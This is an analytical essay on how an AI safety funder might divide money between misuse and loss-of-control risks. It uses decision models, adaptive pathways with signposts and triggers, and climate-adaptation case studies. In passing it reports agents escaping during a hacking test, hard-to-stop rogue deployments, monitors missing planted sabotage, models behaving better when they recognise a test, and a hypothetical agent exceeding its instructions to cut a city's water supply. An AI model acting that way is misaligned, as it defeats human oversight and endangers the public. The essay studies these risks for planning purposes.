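The small model has so few uncertain factors that ordinary algebra gives the exact boundary between failure and success. With misuse's tractability fixed at 2, the two splits leave these losses:

- 80/20: M · exp(−1.6) + C · exp(−0.2b)
- 50/50: M · exp(−1) + C · exp(−0.5b)

The 80/20 split does worse when

C · [exp(−0.2b) − exp(−0.5b)] > M · [exp(−1) − exp(−1.6)]

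The left side is the loss-of-control harm that the funder would prevent by moving 30% of the budget there. The right side is the extra misuse harm that would follow. Since exp(−1) − exp(−1.6) is 0.166, dividing both sides by M and by the first bracket gives the condition for failure:

C/M > 0.166 / [exp(−0.2b) − exp(−0.5b)]

If loss of control is as tractable as misuse (b = 2), the bracket is 0.670 − 0.368 = 0.302, and 80/20 fails when C/M is above about 0.55. If money hardly reduces loss of control (b = 0.2), the bracket is only 0.961 − 0.905 = 0.056, and 80/20 fails when C/M is above about 3. The same formula gives the boundary for other values:

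| Tractability of loss of control (b) | 80/20 does worse than 50/50 when C/M is above |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.66 |

A funder can therefore be wrong to choose 80/20 even if it correctly believes that misuse is the larger risk. For example, if loss of control is 60% as large as misuse and equally tractable, 50/50 is better. As in F3, 80/20 can also be right when loss of control is the larger risk. Cutting b from 2 to 0.2 affects this choice as much as shrinking the risk of loss of control by a factor of more than five.

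The boundary rises again at high values of b because the first fifth of the budget then prevents most of the harm from loss of control. At b = 6 it prevents 70% of that harm, so additional money can prevent little more. High tractability is therefore not always a reason to spend more on loss of control.

Boxes can only approximate this curved boundary. Suppose the analysts sample futures evenly, with C/M between 0 and 2 and b between 0.2 and 2. The 80/20 split fails in 54% of them. Two simple boxes, chosen by hand for their round numbers, describe the failures like this:

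| Conditions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| C/M above 0.7 | 96% | 80% |
| C/M above 0.7 and b above 0.7 | 84% | 96% |

The first box flags the 80/20 split as likely to fail whenever loss of control is at least 70% as large as misuse. This rule is easy to remember, but one in five of the cases it flags is a false alarm. Adding a condition on tractability removes most of the false alarms but also excludes some real failures.

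### The value of learning about tractability

Much of the argument over the split is about how dangerous each risk is. The boundary shows when a funder would do better to study whether its money can reduce the danger. When C/M is between 0.5 and 3, either 80/20 or 50/50 could be better depending on b, so a study of b could change the choice. Below 0.5, 80/20 is better at every value of b, and above 3, 50/50 is better for any b between 0.2 and 2, so a study of b could not change the choice in those cases.

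Suppose that M is 10 and C is 20, and that the funder thinks b is equally likely to be 2 or 0.2. The three splits then give these losses:

| Split | b = 2 | b = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 15.4 | 21.2 | 18.3 |
| 50/50 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 16.4 |
| 20/80 | 10.7 | 23.7 | 17.2 |

Without more information, the funder should choose 50/50 and expect a loss of 16.4. A study that revealed b first would let the funder choose 20/80 if b is 2 and 80/20 if b is 0.2, reducing the expected loss to 16.0. That reduction of 0.4 would justify spending up to about 6% of the whole budget on the study.

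This assumes the study gives a conclusive answer before the funder has to choose. Real research on tractability would be slower and less conclusive. A team might test whether a monitoring method still works as agents get better at evading it, and learn something about current agents but less about future ones. Still, the calculation supports one of Resolution's arguments for its own grant, that a failed attempt to solve alignment could show why the problem is hard. Bad news about a research field can be worth more than good news if the funder is willing to act on it. In the model, learning that b is 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.5 because the funder can move money to misuse, while learning that b is 2 lowers the loss by only 0.3.

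### Scenarios compared with forecasts

Robust decision making gives people a set of contrasting futures to consider, instead of the forecast a traditional analysis would give. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this changes what people choose. Participants were asked to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, with both economic and environmental goals. They used a computer dashboard to explore the options and a wide range of futures.

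*Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023), an account of a talk by Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, describes the study's design in more detail. The fishery had 79 possible combinations of policies. Eighteen had relatively high expected value, and the researchers had designed five of those to do well over a wide range of futures. They randomly assigned each participant to a display organised around scenarios or one organised around forecasts, and only the forecast display gave concrete likelihoods.

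Both groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding strategies with high expected value. But the people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the greater attention these participants paid to worst-case futures. The people who saw forecasts did not appear to benefit from having the likelihoods, and they were more likely to say that they had imagined a single future and planned for it.

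The scenario group gained robustness without doing worse on expected value, which is encouraging for robust decision making. But whether it decided better depends on how much one values robustness, and Parker considered both groups' decisions reasonable. Attention to worst cases can also mislead, as Wald's rule did in the small model.

The result also concerns only part of the method's purpose. The Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, which describes the project behind the experiment, proposed measuring whether scenarios help people discover a good adaptive strategy that was not among their initial options. That would have tested the sixth step, revising the plan, but the published finding is about which strategies people chose.

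Other evidence is thin. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. The two that tested whether scenarios change people's confidence reached opposite conclusions. Separately, *The Forecast Trap* uses another fisheries example to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead to clearly worse results.

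Scenarios can introduce errors of their own. Parker warned that a vivid story is easier to imagine and may therefore seem more likely than it is. Adding details can make this worse, because people may find "a hot, urbanised future" more believable than "a hot future", although the second includes the first. Presenting several scenarios side by side can also suggest that they are equally likely. An account of an AI agent escaping from a laboratory, or of a terrorist growing a virus with a chatbot's help, could cause all three errors. A box defined only by ranges of numbers avoids some of them, provided it isn't given a memorable name.

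### Ranges that act as probabilities

Analysts who refuse to assign probabilities still have to decide which values to sample. In the example above, the 80/20 split failed in 54% of futures when C/M ranged from 0 to 2. It fails in 22% if C/M ranges from 0 to 1, and in 76% if C/M ranges from 0 to 4. Reading any of these figures as the plan's chance of failing means accepting a probability distribution that nobody has defended.

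The failure rate depends on how the samples are spaced as well as on their range. If the analysts sample b so that as many futures fall between 0.2 and 0.4 as between 1 and 2, the failure rate drops from 54% to 39%, although neither range has changed. Both kinds of spacing are common, so a team that wanted to protect the 80/20 split could choose the one with the lower failure rate without appearing to do anything unusual.

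Supporters of the method can reply that the boundary doesn't depend on how many futures the analysts place on either side. With b = 2, 80/20 fails when C/M is above 0.55, and each party can apply its own probabilities to that boundary. This is a good reply when the analysts can draw the boundary, as they can with two factors. With 30 factors they rely on PRIM, whose boxes depend on counting futures. Even the density of a fixed box changes with the sample. For example, the density of "C/M above 0.7" rises from 80% to 91% if the range of C/M extends to 4. Analysts can check whether other ranges and spacings change the answer, make the ranges wide enough to include every party's view, and avoid quoting failure rates as if they were forecasts.

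### Failures that do not fit in a box

Each straight side of a PRIM box is a limit on one factor. Ter Horst and colleagues tested how well these boxes capture other shapes. They generated 10,000 points for each shape and blurred its edges, because real models rarely have sharp ones. On a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, PRIM's box had 79% coverage and 80% density. On a barbell (two circles joined by a narrow bar), PRIM drew a box around each circle and left out the bar, with 68% coverage and 93% density.

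More flexible algorithms did not do clearly better. CART needed three boxes for the rectangle, with 70% coverage and 86% density. Another algorithm, which could draw slanted boundaries, still split the rectangle into two regions, and its 80% coverage and 84% density were only slightly better than PRIM's. Slanted boundaries are also harder to explain because each rule combines several factors in one inequality. ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. They tested only two simple shapes, so the support for PRIM is modest, but the results are enough to doubt that a more sophisticated algorithm would solve the problem.

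Coverage counts every failure equally, so it does not show whether the failures a box misses are mild enough to accept. With M at 10, the two-condition box for the 80/20 split leaves out a future in which C is 20 and b is 0.6, where 80/20 does 1.3 worse than 50/50. The box includes a future in which C is 8 and b is 1, where 80/20 does only 0.04 worse. An analyst can list the worst failures outside the box and check whether they need a second box.

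### Failures the model cannot produce

A search can only find failures that the model can represent. The small model treats the two risks as separate, so in that model money spent on misuse can never increase loss of control. The Hugging Face incident suggests that it sometimes can. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which helps address misuse, and the agents escaped during the test. Trying more values of M, C and b would not reveal such cases.

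Robalino and Lempert based their conclusions on only six of their model's 30 uncertain inputs, so they had an algorithm search the others for plausible futures that would contradict those conclusions. It ran for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found none. Such a search protects against overlooking parts of a model, but not against a mistake in the model's structure. Analysts who suspect such a mistake can test the same plan in several models built on different theories, or ask outsiders to find ways to defeat it.

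Asking people for more extreme possibilities before building the model may also help. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which participants chose values for extreme outcomes. The instructions expressed the uncertainty in one of three ways, including "probable" and "plausible", and Derbyshire reports that the adapted method works. But somebody still has to think of the missing factor. The analysts in RAND's study of terrorism insurance discovered how much government compensation mattered only because they had decided to vary it.

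## Adaptive pathways and when the split should change

With adaptive pathways, a funder that knows what conditions would make its split fail can adopt the split for now, watch for those conditions and prepare its next move in advance. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) recall in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* that new climate scenarios had forced the Netherlands to change regulations and update its plans, so planners wanted a method that depended less on any one set of scenarios. AI funders have a similar problem with forecasts, which moved by a year or more during 2026.

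### From objectives to a map

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out the method and tried it on a simplified version of the lower Rhine:

1. Set objectives that people can check. For the Rhine, these were no floods for 100 years, water shortages no more than about once a decade, and no harm to nature.
2. Compare the present situation and a range of futures with the objectives, to see where they fall short.
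3. List possible actions.
4. For each action, find its "tipping point", the condition at which it no longer meets the objectives, and estimate when that will happen. The existing Dutch plan had about 30 years left, and improvements could add about ten.
5. Draw a map of the possible sequences of actions.
6. Choose a few preferred pathways, which may reflect different views of what matters.
7. Choose signposts (indicators to monitor) and triggers (the values at which a prepared decision takes effect).
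8. Write a plan that separates what to do now, what to do now to keep later actions possible, and what to leave for later.

The planners then carry out the first actions and start monitoring. If an assumption behind the plan fails, they review the whole plan.

The pathways map looks like a metro map, with a line for each action and stations where planners can change lines. In one example, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and planners can choose from four replacements. Two work for a century in every scenario. A third lasts about five years before planners have to change again, and the fourth lasts the century in all but one scenario. The dates need only be approximate, such as "within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest".

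The 80/20 split would be one line on a funder's adaptive pathways map. In the small model, if money reduces both risks equally well, this split reaches its tipping point when the risk from loss of control grows to about 55% of the risk from misuse. Nobody can measure that ratio directly, so the funder has to choose signposts that provide indirect evidence of it.

A funder on an adaptive pathway pays now for work that cannot wait and writes down what would make it change course. This differs from waiting, which means doing nothing about the uncertain risk and hoping the right choice will become obvious.

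Regular budget reviews don't replace signposts, because such reviews mostly look back at whether actions worked, while signposts help planners see when the next action is due. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) reports that some people involved in the Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, doubted that they needed signposts because they already updated the plan every six years. A pathway still needs review dates, because its triggers cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

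### How much warning a plan needs

Waiting for a trigger works only if

warning time ≥ decision delay + lead time

Warning time is the time between the trigger and the moment the action has to be working. Suppose a funder needs a year to approve a research programme and choose a team, and the programme then needs three years to produce a usable method. The trigger has to come at least four years before anyone needs the method.

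The forecasts of November 2026 give very different answers for this programme. They refer to different milestones, but for simplicity each date can stand for the year in which the method is needed:

| Forecast | Method needed in | Latest year for the trigger | What this means in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | 2023 | The programme is too late |
| Patel | 2030 | 2026 | Start now, without waiting for a trigger |
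| Erdil | 2040 | 2036 | Waiting is possible if a trigger will come in time |

A forecast of long timelines doesn't guarantee a long warning. Even Erdil gives some chance to a software-only singularity within three years. A signpost that changed only when the singularity began would give the funder at most months of warning.

The funder could also wait to see whose forecast is right. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed. The funder would know much more by the end of 2027. But if it only started deciding then, the programme would finish at the end of 2031, which is soon enough if Erdil is right but too late if Kokotajlo is.

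Other kinds of work need less warning. These durations are illustrative:

| Work | Decision delay | Lead time | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring by an existing team | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months |
| Emergency grants for cyber defence | 1 month | 5 months | 6 months |
| A new team to test AI models | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months |
| A disease surveillance network | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
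| A programme of alignment research | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| Training specialists from scratch | 1 year | 4 years | 5 years |

The first two can wait for a trigger, provided the teams already exist. The last three have to start before a trigger, or the funder has to accept that they may come too late. The testing team should also start early, because someone has to monitor the signposts. Long lead times are no reason to favour loss of control over misuse, since work on both risks includes slow and fast projects.

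The funder can also shorten the wait by having its board approve the research programme in advance, subject to a trigger. The decision might then take one month instead of a year, and the programme would need 37 months' warning instead of 48.

### A pathway for a funder

In a 2025 roundtable at the US Capitol, experts asked for signposts based on what AI systems can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that the experts considered many existing benchmarks poorly suited to this purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes research that could supply better signposts for loss of control, including work on predicting dangerous capabilities and on how well automated monitors perform.

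Suppose a funder has already paid for the shared measures. It starts with 40% of the remaining budget for misuse, 40% for loss of control and 20% in an uncommitted reserve. Neither risk's share may fall below 30%. When a trigger is reached, the funder shifts the number of percentage points shown in the last column, taking them first from the reserve and then from the other risk's share.

| Risk | Signpost | Trigger | Shift |
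|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Help with laboratory work | A trial finds that AI at least doubles novices' success, and chance is an unlikely explanation | 10 points to biosecurity |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks run mostly by AI | Two attacks in a year each shut an essential service for a week | 5 points to cyber defence |
| Misuse | Models that anyone can download | One gives as much dangerous biological help as the best commercial model without its filters | 5 points to DNA screening and similar defences |
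| Misuse | Bioweapons activity | Two governments independently report a new group using AI to develop a pathogen | 10 points to biosecurity |
| Loss of control | Rogue deployments | Outside evaluators conclude that agents could start one that is very hard to shut down | 10 points to containment |
| Loss of control | AI's effect on AI research | Two independent estimates find that AI speeds up progress at least 1.5 times | 5 points to measures that work within months |
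| Loss of control | Monitoring | The best monitors miss more than one in ten planted acts of sabotage | 5 points to better monitoring |
| Loss of control | Tractability | Leading alignment methods fail on two successive generations of models | 10 points from alignment research to misuse |

The numbers are illustrative, but some of the triggers are close to being met. METR already considered a small rogue deployment plausible early in 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up, which would count as the first of the two estimates of AI's effect on research.

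Under the last row, money moves away from loss of control because research has gone badly, even though the danger may have grown. This follows from the small model, in which money should go where it still prevents harm. Some board members would reject this shift and argue that failed research is a reason to work on slowing AI development instead. The board should debate this when it adopts the pathway, because the disagreement will be harder to settle once research has gone badly.

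The funder reviews the pathway on 1 June 2027 and every six months after that. On 1 June 2028, it divides any remaining reserve equally between the two risks.

### An incident that could count under either heading

Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent shuts down a city's water supply for nine days. An AI company's customer had told the agent to test a business network's security. The customer says the agent went far beyond its instructions, the AI company says the customer planned the attack, and the records fit both accounts.

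The attack on the city's water moves no money, whether it was misuse or loss of control. If it was misuse, it is only the first of the two cyberattacks needed to reach a trigger. If it was loss of control, it brings no trigger closer, because none of the four signposts counts loss-of-control incidents. The pathway keeps the board from rewriting its budget in a panic, but it also leaves the funder with no response to the attack.

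A better pathway would have a rule for serious incidents of unknown cause. The funder could immediately move five points from the reserve to measures that help in either case, such as monitoring and incident reporting, and pay for an investigation due within 90 days. If the investigators blame the customer, the incident counts towards the cyberattack trigger. If they blame the agent, outside evaluators reassess the risk of rogue deployments. The rule would also stop the misuse and loss-of-control teams from both claiming money for the same event.

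It is realistic to expect some delay in finding the cause, as in the July 2026 incident. The rule's weakness is that the funder has already paid for the shared measures, so putting another five points into them may achieve little.

### False alarms and missed alarms

*Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) examines where to set a trigger. A low trigger causes more false alarms, and so more unnecessary action, while a high one misses more cases where action is needed. In the paper's simplest example, acting costs $1 million and failing to act when necessary costs $2 million, so acting is worthwhile if the probability that it is needed exceeds 50%. If failing to act cost $20 million, that threshold would fall to 5%. A funder that believes loss of control would be irreversible should therefore set its triggers for that risk low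 and accept more false alarms.

In their 2018 paper, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that a weak signal may be enough to start research or preparations, while large, long-term investments usually need a stronger one. The funder could treat one estimate that AI is speeding up its own development as a reason to line up grantees, and a second such estimate as a reason to pay them.

Readings of AI progress are noisy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in a scenario their group had published, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By November, the group calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but a funder using only one as a signpost could have been reassured or alarmed that year,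 depending on which it chose.

METR's estimate for Anthropic, which prompted the November forecast, also depends on the analysts' assumptions. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company and estimated that its models' combined test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Under other assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that growth in computing power for training could not explain the change, but the public version of its report left out the evidence for that conclusion. A board member who doubts the estimate cannot check it, so it makes a poor trigger by itself.

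Indicators can also become targets. A team that gains ten points when a trigger is reached has a reason to conclude that it has been, and a company that fears regulation has a reason to keep its models' scores just below the line. If developers train their monitors on the same planted sabotage that the funder uses as a test, the catch rate will rise, but real sabotage will be no easier to catch. The funder can keep some tests secret and let evaluators whose budget doesn't depend on the result decide whether a trigger has been reached.

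False alarms do more damage when specialists have to move as well as money. A three-year project that loses its funding halfway may produce nothing. The funder should therefore redirect new grants before it cancels old ones. It can also make a shift harder to reverse than to start. For example, it could move money to biosecurity when AI doubles novices' success, but move it back only if later trials find an increase below 30%. This prevents small changes in a measurement from sending specialists back and forth.

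### What a reserve is worth

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more, and some choices destroy it. As the sea rises, Dutch engineers can either let the IJsselmeer, a large lake, rise too, so that excess water still drains by gravity, or keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water for droughts.

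The small model can put a number on the value of a reserve. Suppose again that M is 10, C is 20, and b, the tractability of loss of control, is equally likely to be 2 or 0.2. Committing the whole budget 50/50 gives an expected loss of 16.4. The funder could instead commit 40% to each risk and hold 20% until it learns b:

| What the funder learns | Where the reserve goes | Final split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
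| b = 2 | Loss of control | 40/60 | 10.5 |
| b = 0.2 | Misuse | 60/40 | 21.5 |

The option lowers the expected loss by 0.4, to 16.0. The funder would gain about as much by keeping its whole budget free and choosing among 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80 once it knew b, so a modest reserve can capture most of the benefit of flexibility.

But a delay or a wrong signal can cancel the gain. If money from the reserve achieves about 22% less because it arrives late, the funder would have done just as well by splitting everything 50/50 at the start. If the signal about b is wrong more than about 37% of the time, the funder would do better to ignore it and divide the reserve equally. Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, which is a reason not to hold a large reserve, or at least to spend it soon.

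Keeping options open takes security as well as money. In his interview with Patel, Christiano argues that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligent system during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models getting out of control. If he is right, a trigger for slowing down is useless unless companies already have the security that makes slowing down possible.

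### Threats that give no gradual signal

The method works best when a danger grows slowly and visibly. Haasnoot and colleagues (2018) note that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal. They accept that waiting for a signal may be too risky when an action has a long lead time and being late would have severe consequences.

A signpost can also work well for one danger but not for another. Raso and colleagues tested signposts for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam that protects part of the Netherlands from storm surges. The average rate of sea level rise over ten years reliably detected when faster sea level rise had made the dam unsafe. When stronger storms were the cause, this rate was almost the same as it is today. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, could detect both kinds of danger.

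An AI benchmark that measures average performance could have the same weakness as the ten-year average, tracking the steady growth of a model's abilities but missing rare behaviour that does great damage. Unlike the sea, a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere. People planning a biological attack also hide their preparations, so for both dangers a signpost that shows no warning is weak evidence of safety.

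How much warning funders will get depends partly on how AI develops. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that people should treat AI as a normal technology unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He doesn't expect any single laboratory breakthrough to put everyone out of work suddenly. If the dangers of AI also spread gradually, funders will have time to see them coming. But a loss-of-control trigger would matter most if there were a discontinuity, which is the case he sets aside.

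When no trigger keeps both false and missed alarms rare, Raso and colleagues recommend finding a better signpost or using a fixed plan that works in many futures. They improved one unreliable signpost for the dam by adding data from four nearby measuring stations, although some risk of error remained. AI safety funders can do something similar for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to count. They have no comparable record of engineered pandemics or irreversible losses of control, and the first one could be the disaster itself. Most of the money for those two dangers should therefore be part of the guaranteed minimum for each risk, which does not depend on a trigger.

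## The record in climate adaptation

Planners who deal with floods and droughts have used adaptive pathways and robust decision making for more than a decade. A good plan can still end up in a drawer, so four tests help in judging their record:

- Use: did planners apply the method to a real decision?
- Influence: did they decide differently because of it?
- Implementation: did anyone carry out the decision?
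- Outcomes: did people end up better off than they would have under conventional planning?

A published plan is enough to show that planners used the method, but it is harder to show that the method influenced their decisions, because that depends on what they would have done without it.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier protects London from North Sea storm surges, and its builders meant it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began a six-year project to decide how to protect London for the rest of the century.

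The project team did not know how high the water would get. Its central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100. For the worst case it first guessed 4.2 metres, then lowered this to 2.7 metres after new modelling. It drew up four long-term options: improving the existing defences, storing floodwater, building a new barrier, and building a barrage across the river. The existing defences could cope with a rise of up to about 2.3 metres if engineers improved them in steps:

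| Rise in sea level | Action |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Rotate the barrier's gates further to hold back higher water, and restore the high walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier itself and raise the defences downstream |

A rise of 4.2 metres would require a barrage. But all four options involve much the same work until the sea has risen by more than 50 centimetres, and switching between them would still be cheap at that point. Lowering the worst case to 2.7 metres therefore did not change what London should do first. Raising the existing defences was close to a no-regret measure, meaning one worth its cost in every future considered.

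The planners worked out a decision date for each action from its threshold and lead time. They expected to choose a long-term option around 2050, or sooner if their ten indicators changed faster than predicted. The most important were sea level and surge height.

The method's influence on the decision is less clear. Coastal engineers had traditionally designed defences for a single best estimate, which could have committed London to one large project. But a conventional planner might also have put off replacing the barrier, because it already gave a very high standard of protection. The team still ranked its long-term options by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a new barrier at Long Reach, further downstream, came narrowly ahead of improving the existing system. The pathways did clearly add a schedule of decisions, with dates that later officials had to check.

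The officials did check them. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a cycle of monitoring every five years and updating the plan every ten. The monitoring review of 2021 found that sea level rise in the estuary had accelerated in recent decades and that flood defences were deteriorating faster. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed as a result of the first full review:

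| Decision or work | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | By 2040, after 5 years of planning | By 2040, after 10–15 years of planning |
| Choose the barrier's long-term replacement | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Preferred replacement | Upgrade the barrier or build at Long Reach | All options open, to be reassessed by 2030 |

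Planners brought the upstream work forward by 15 years because of how often the barrier closes. Its operators need to keep closures to an average of 50 a year or fewer to leave enough time for maintenance, and higher walls upstream let them leave the gates open more often. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes the model that led to this change, which simulates future closures from sea level rise, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and forecast accuracy. The date for choosing a replacement moved because planning and approval need more time. A review can therefore find that a plan is running late even if the danger is growing no faster than expected.

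In August 2026, senior Environment Agency officials told ministers that the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070 because its gates close more often than anticipated, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Greenwich Wire (2026). Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that construction could take up to 30 years and that closures may reach 50 a year by 2035. If construction takes 30 years, a replacement due in 2070 requires a decision by 2040, as the plan assumes. A replacement due in 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one due in 2050 would have required a decision by 2020.

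Some of the plan is under way. ICE's *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)* describes a £450 million programme that began work on the defences in 2015. Monitoring has also continued. The update log of the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) shows that the agency published a summary of its 15-year review in August 2026.

The later steps lack funding. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates the cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, and says the government's flood defence grants will not cover it. The officials who spoke to the Financial Times put the cost of a new barrier alone at £20 billion or more. Responsibility is also divided, because the Environment Agency expects the owners of the riverside defences to raise them. Rosanes reports that some of the agency's staff doubt that the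 upstream work is feasible with so many landowners involved.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands arranged funding and responsibility in advance by giving its Delta Programme a commissioner, a dedicated fund and a basis in law. In their 2024 review of adaptive pathways, Haasnoot and colleagues use the programme as their example of the commitment such plans need.

Drawing up pathways, or possible sequences of measures for the rivers, led some of the programme's participants to notice that they had been favouring certain combinations of wider riverbeds and higher levees without saying so. Haasnoot and colleagues report that the participants found more options than they had imagined and concluded that ignoring these options could lock the country into a poor choice.

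It is harder to show that pathways changed a particular decision. In 2008 a government committee recommended letting the IJsselmeer rise by up to 1.5 metres. Six years later the Delta Programme chose to install pumps and keep the lake's average winter level unchanged until 2050. The later plan seems more flexible, but economists had also found that pumps would be much cheaper, so a conventional analysis might have led to the same choice.

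The programme's implementation has gone well so far. New legal standards for dykes took effect in 2017, and engineers are strengthening the dykes to meet them by 2050. But the Dutch had a long tradition of collective flood defence before pathways maps existed, so this progress is not due to the method alone.

### New Zealand's decade of practice

New Zealand took up adaptive pathways early, and they are now central to its national guidance on coastal hazards. An early case was the Hutt River, which runs through Hutt City, near Wellington. The regional council wanted to protect the city for at least 100 years from a flood with a 1-in-440 chance of happening in any year. Researchers combined 12 climate models with four emissions scenarios to produce 48 possible climates, then estimated how often the river would flood in each. Council staff also played a computer game about managing a river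 over many decades, which helped persuade them that a fixed plan could fail.

The council compared six pathways. It had no agreed probabilities for the climate scenarios, so its analysts calculated how likely a scenario would have to be to justify choosing one pathway over another. They also varied the discount rate (how much less a future cost counts than a present one), the construction costs and the flood losses. The council then asked residents about two of the options. The first was to buy land beside the river immediately, and would last for a long time. The second was to start with cheaper work and buy the land about ten years later.

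The staged option looks more like what an adaptive planner would want, but residents overwhelmingly preferred to act at once, and the council agreed. The staged option would have been cheaper for the council, but homeowners did not want to spend ten years wondering whether a future council would still buy their houses. Haasnoot and colleagues add that the money was available then and might not have been later.

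The Hutt River case does well on use and influence because the analysis shaped the options that residents saw. The council has since bought land along the river, and the flood works have become part of RiverLink, a larger project that also covers roads and the city centre.

Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, has had more trouble with implementation. Three councils worked together on a strategy for its eroding coast up to 2120, and in 2018 panels that included residents recommended pathways for each stretch of shore. The councils then spent years deciding who should lead the work and who should pay for it. An independent reviewer recommended that the regional council take charge, and the councils agreed in 2022. In February 2023 Cyclone Gabrielle devastated the region, leaving the councils with an urgent bill for rebuilding. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that responding to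 one disaster can crowd out work on preventing the next.

Planners elsewhere in New Zealand have had similar difficulty turning plans into action. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), a review of the country's decade of practice, describes an "implementation gap" in which people know a good deal about the likely effects of climate change but still struggle to take concrete action in advance. It credits the country's researchers and planners with progress on monitoring systems, triggers and moving communities away from the coast in stages. Most of these improvements in planning will matter only if councils act when they reach a trigger.

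### The Colorado River

One of the largest applications of robust decision making has been on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, and the seven states that share the river published a study of supply and demand up to 2060. RAND's analysts simulated the river and its reservoirs in thousands of futures and used scenario discovery to find out when the system failed. For example, they found that the upstream states would probably fail to deliver the water they owed downstream if two conditions held:

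- the river's long-term average flow was below 13.8 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres)
- in one eight-year drought, the flow averaged less than 11.2 million

The river's flow has averaged roughly 12.5 million acre-feet a year since 2000, so the first condition describes this century fairly well, and the study succeeded as a warning. It compared four packages of measures, such as conserving, reusing and desalinating water, but did not recommend one, and its sponsors did not use it to choose a plan.

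The states agreed on some cuts in 2019, but these were too small. By the summer of 2022 Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, was only about a quarter full, and the federal government was demanding emergency reductions. The study had described such conditions ten years earlier, yet the states were unprepared. The study may have sped up their response, but nobody can show that it did.

The main rules for operating the reservoirs expire at the end of 2026. To plan their replacement, the Bureau of Reclamation again used methods for deep uncertainty. It gave the states, Native American tribes and other groups an online tool for designing their own operating rules and testing them in many futures. In January 2026 it published a draft comparing five alternatives, without naming a preferred one. The states missed federal deadlines for an agreement in November 2025 and February 2026.

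The states had access to the same model and set of futures, and they could all see that the river was shrinking, but they disagreed about who should take less water. An analyst can show which rules keep Lake Mead from running dry, but farmers in one state may still refuse to give up water they believe the law guarantees them.

### Louisiana's coast

Louisiana has lost about 5,000 square kilometres of coastal land since the 1930s, partly because levees stop the Mississippi from depositing new sediment in its delta. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the state created a single authority for flood protection and coastal restoration. The authority has to revise its 50-year master plan regularly. For the 2012 plan, RAND built a model of flood damage and a tool for choosing among projects. Planners compared nearly 400 projects under different assumptions about sea level, land sinking and funding,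 then selected 109. The legislature approved the plan unanimously.

This is good evidence of influence, because the state used the tool directly in choosing projects. It has built many of those projects, including levees, marshes and barrier islands, and the plan has stayed in place through two full revisions and several governors.

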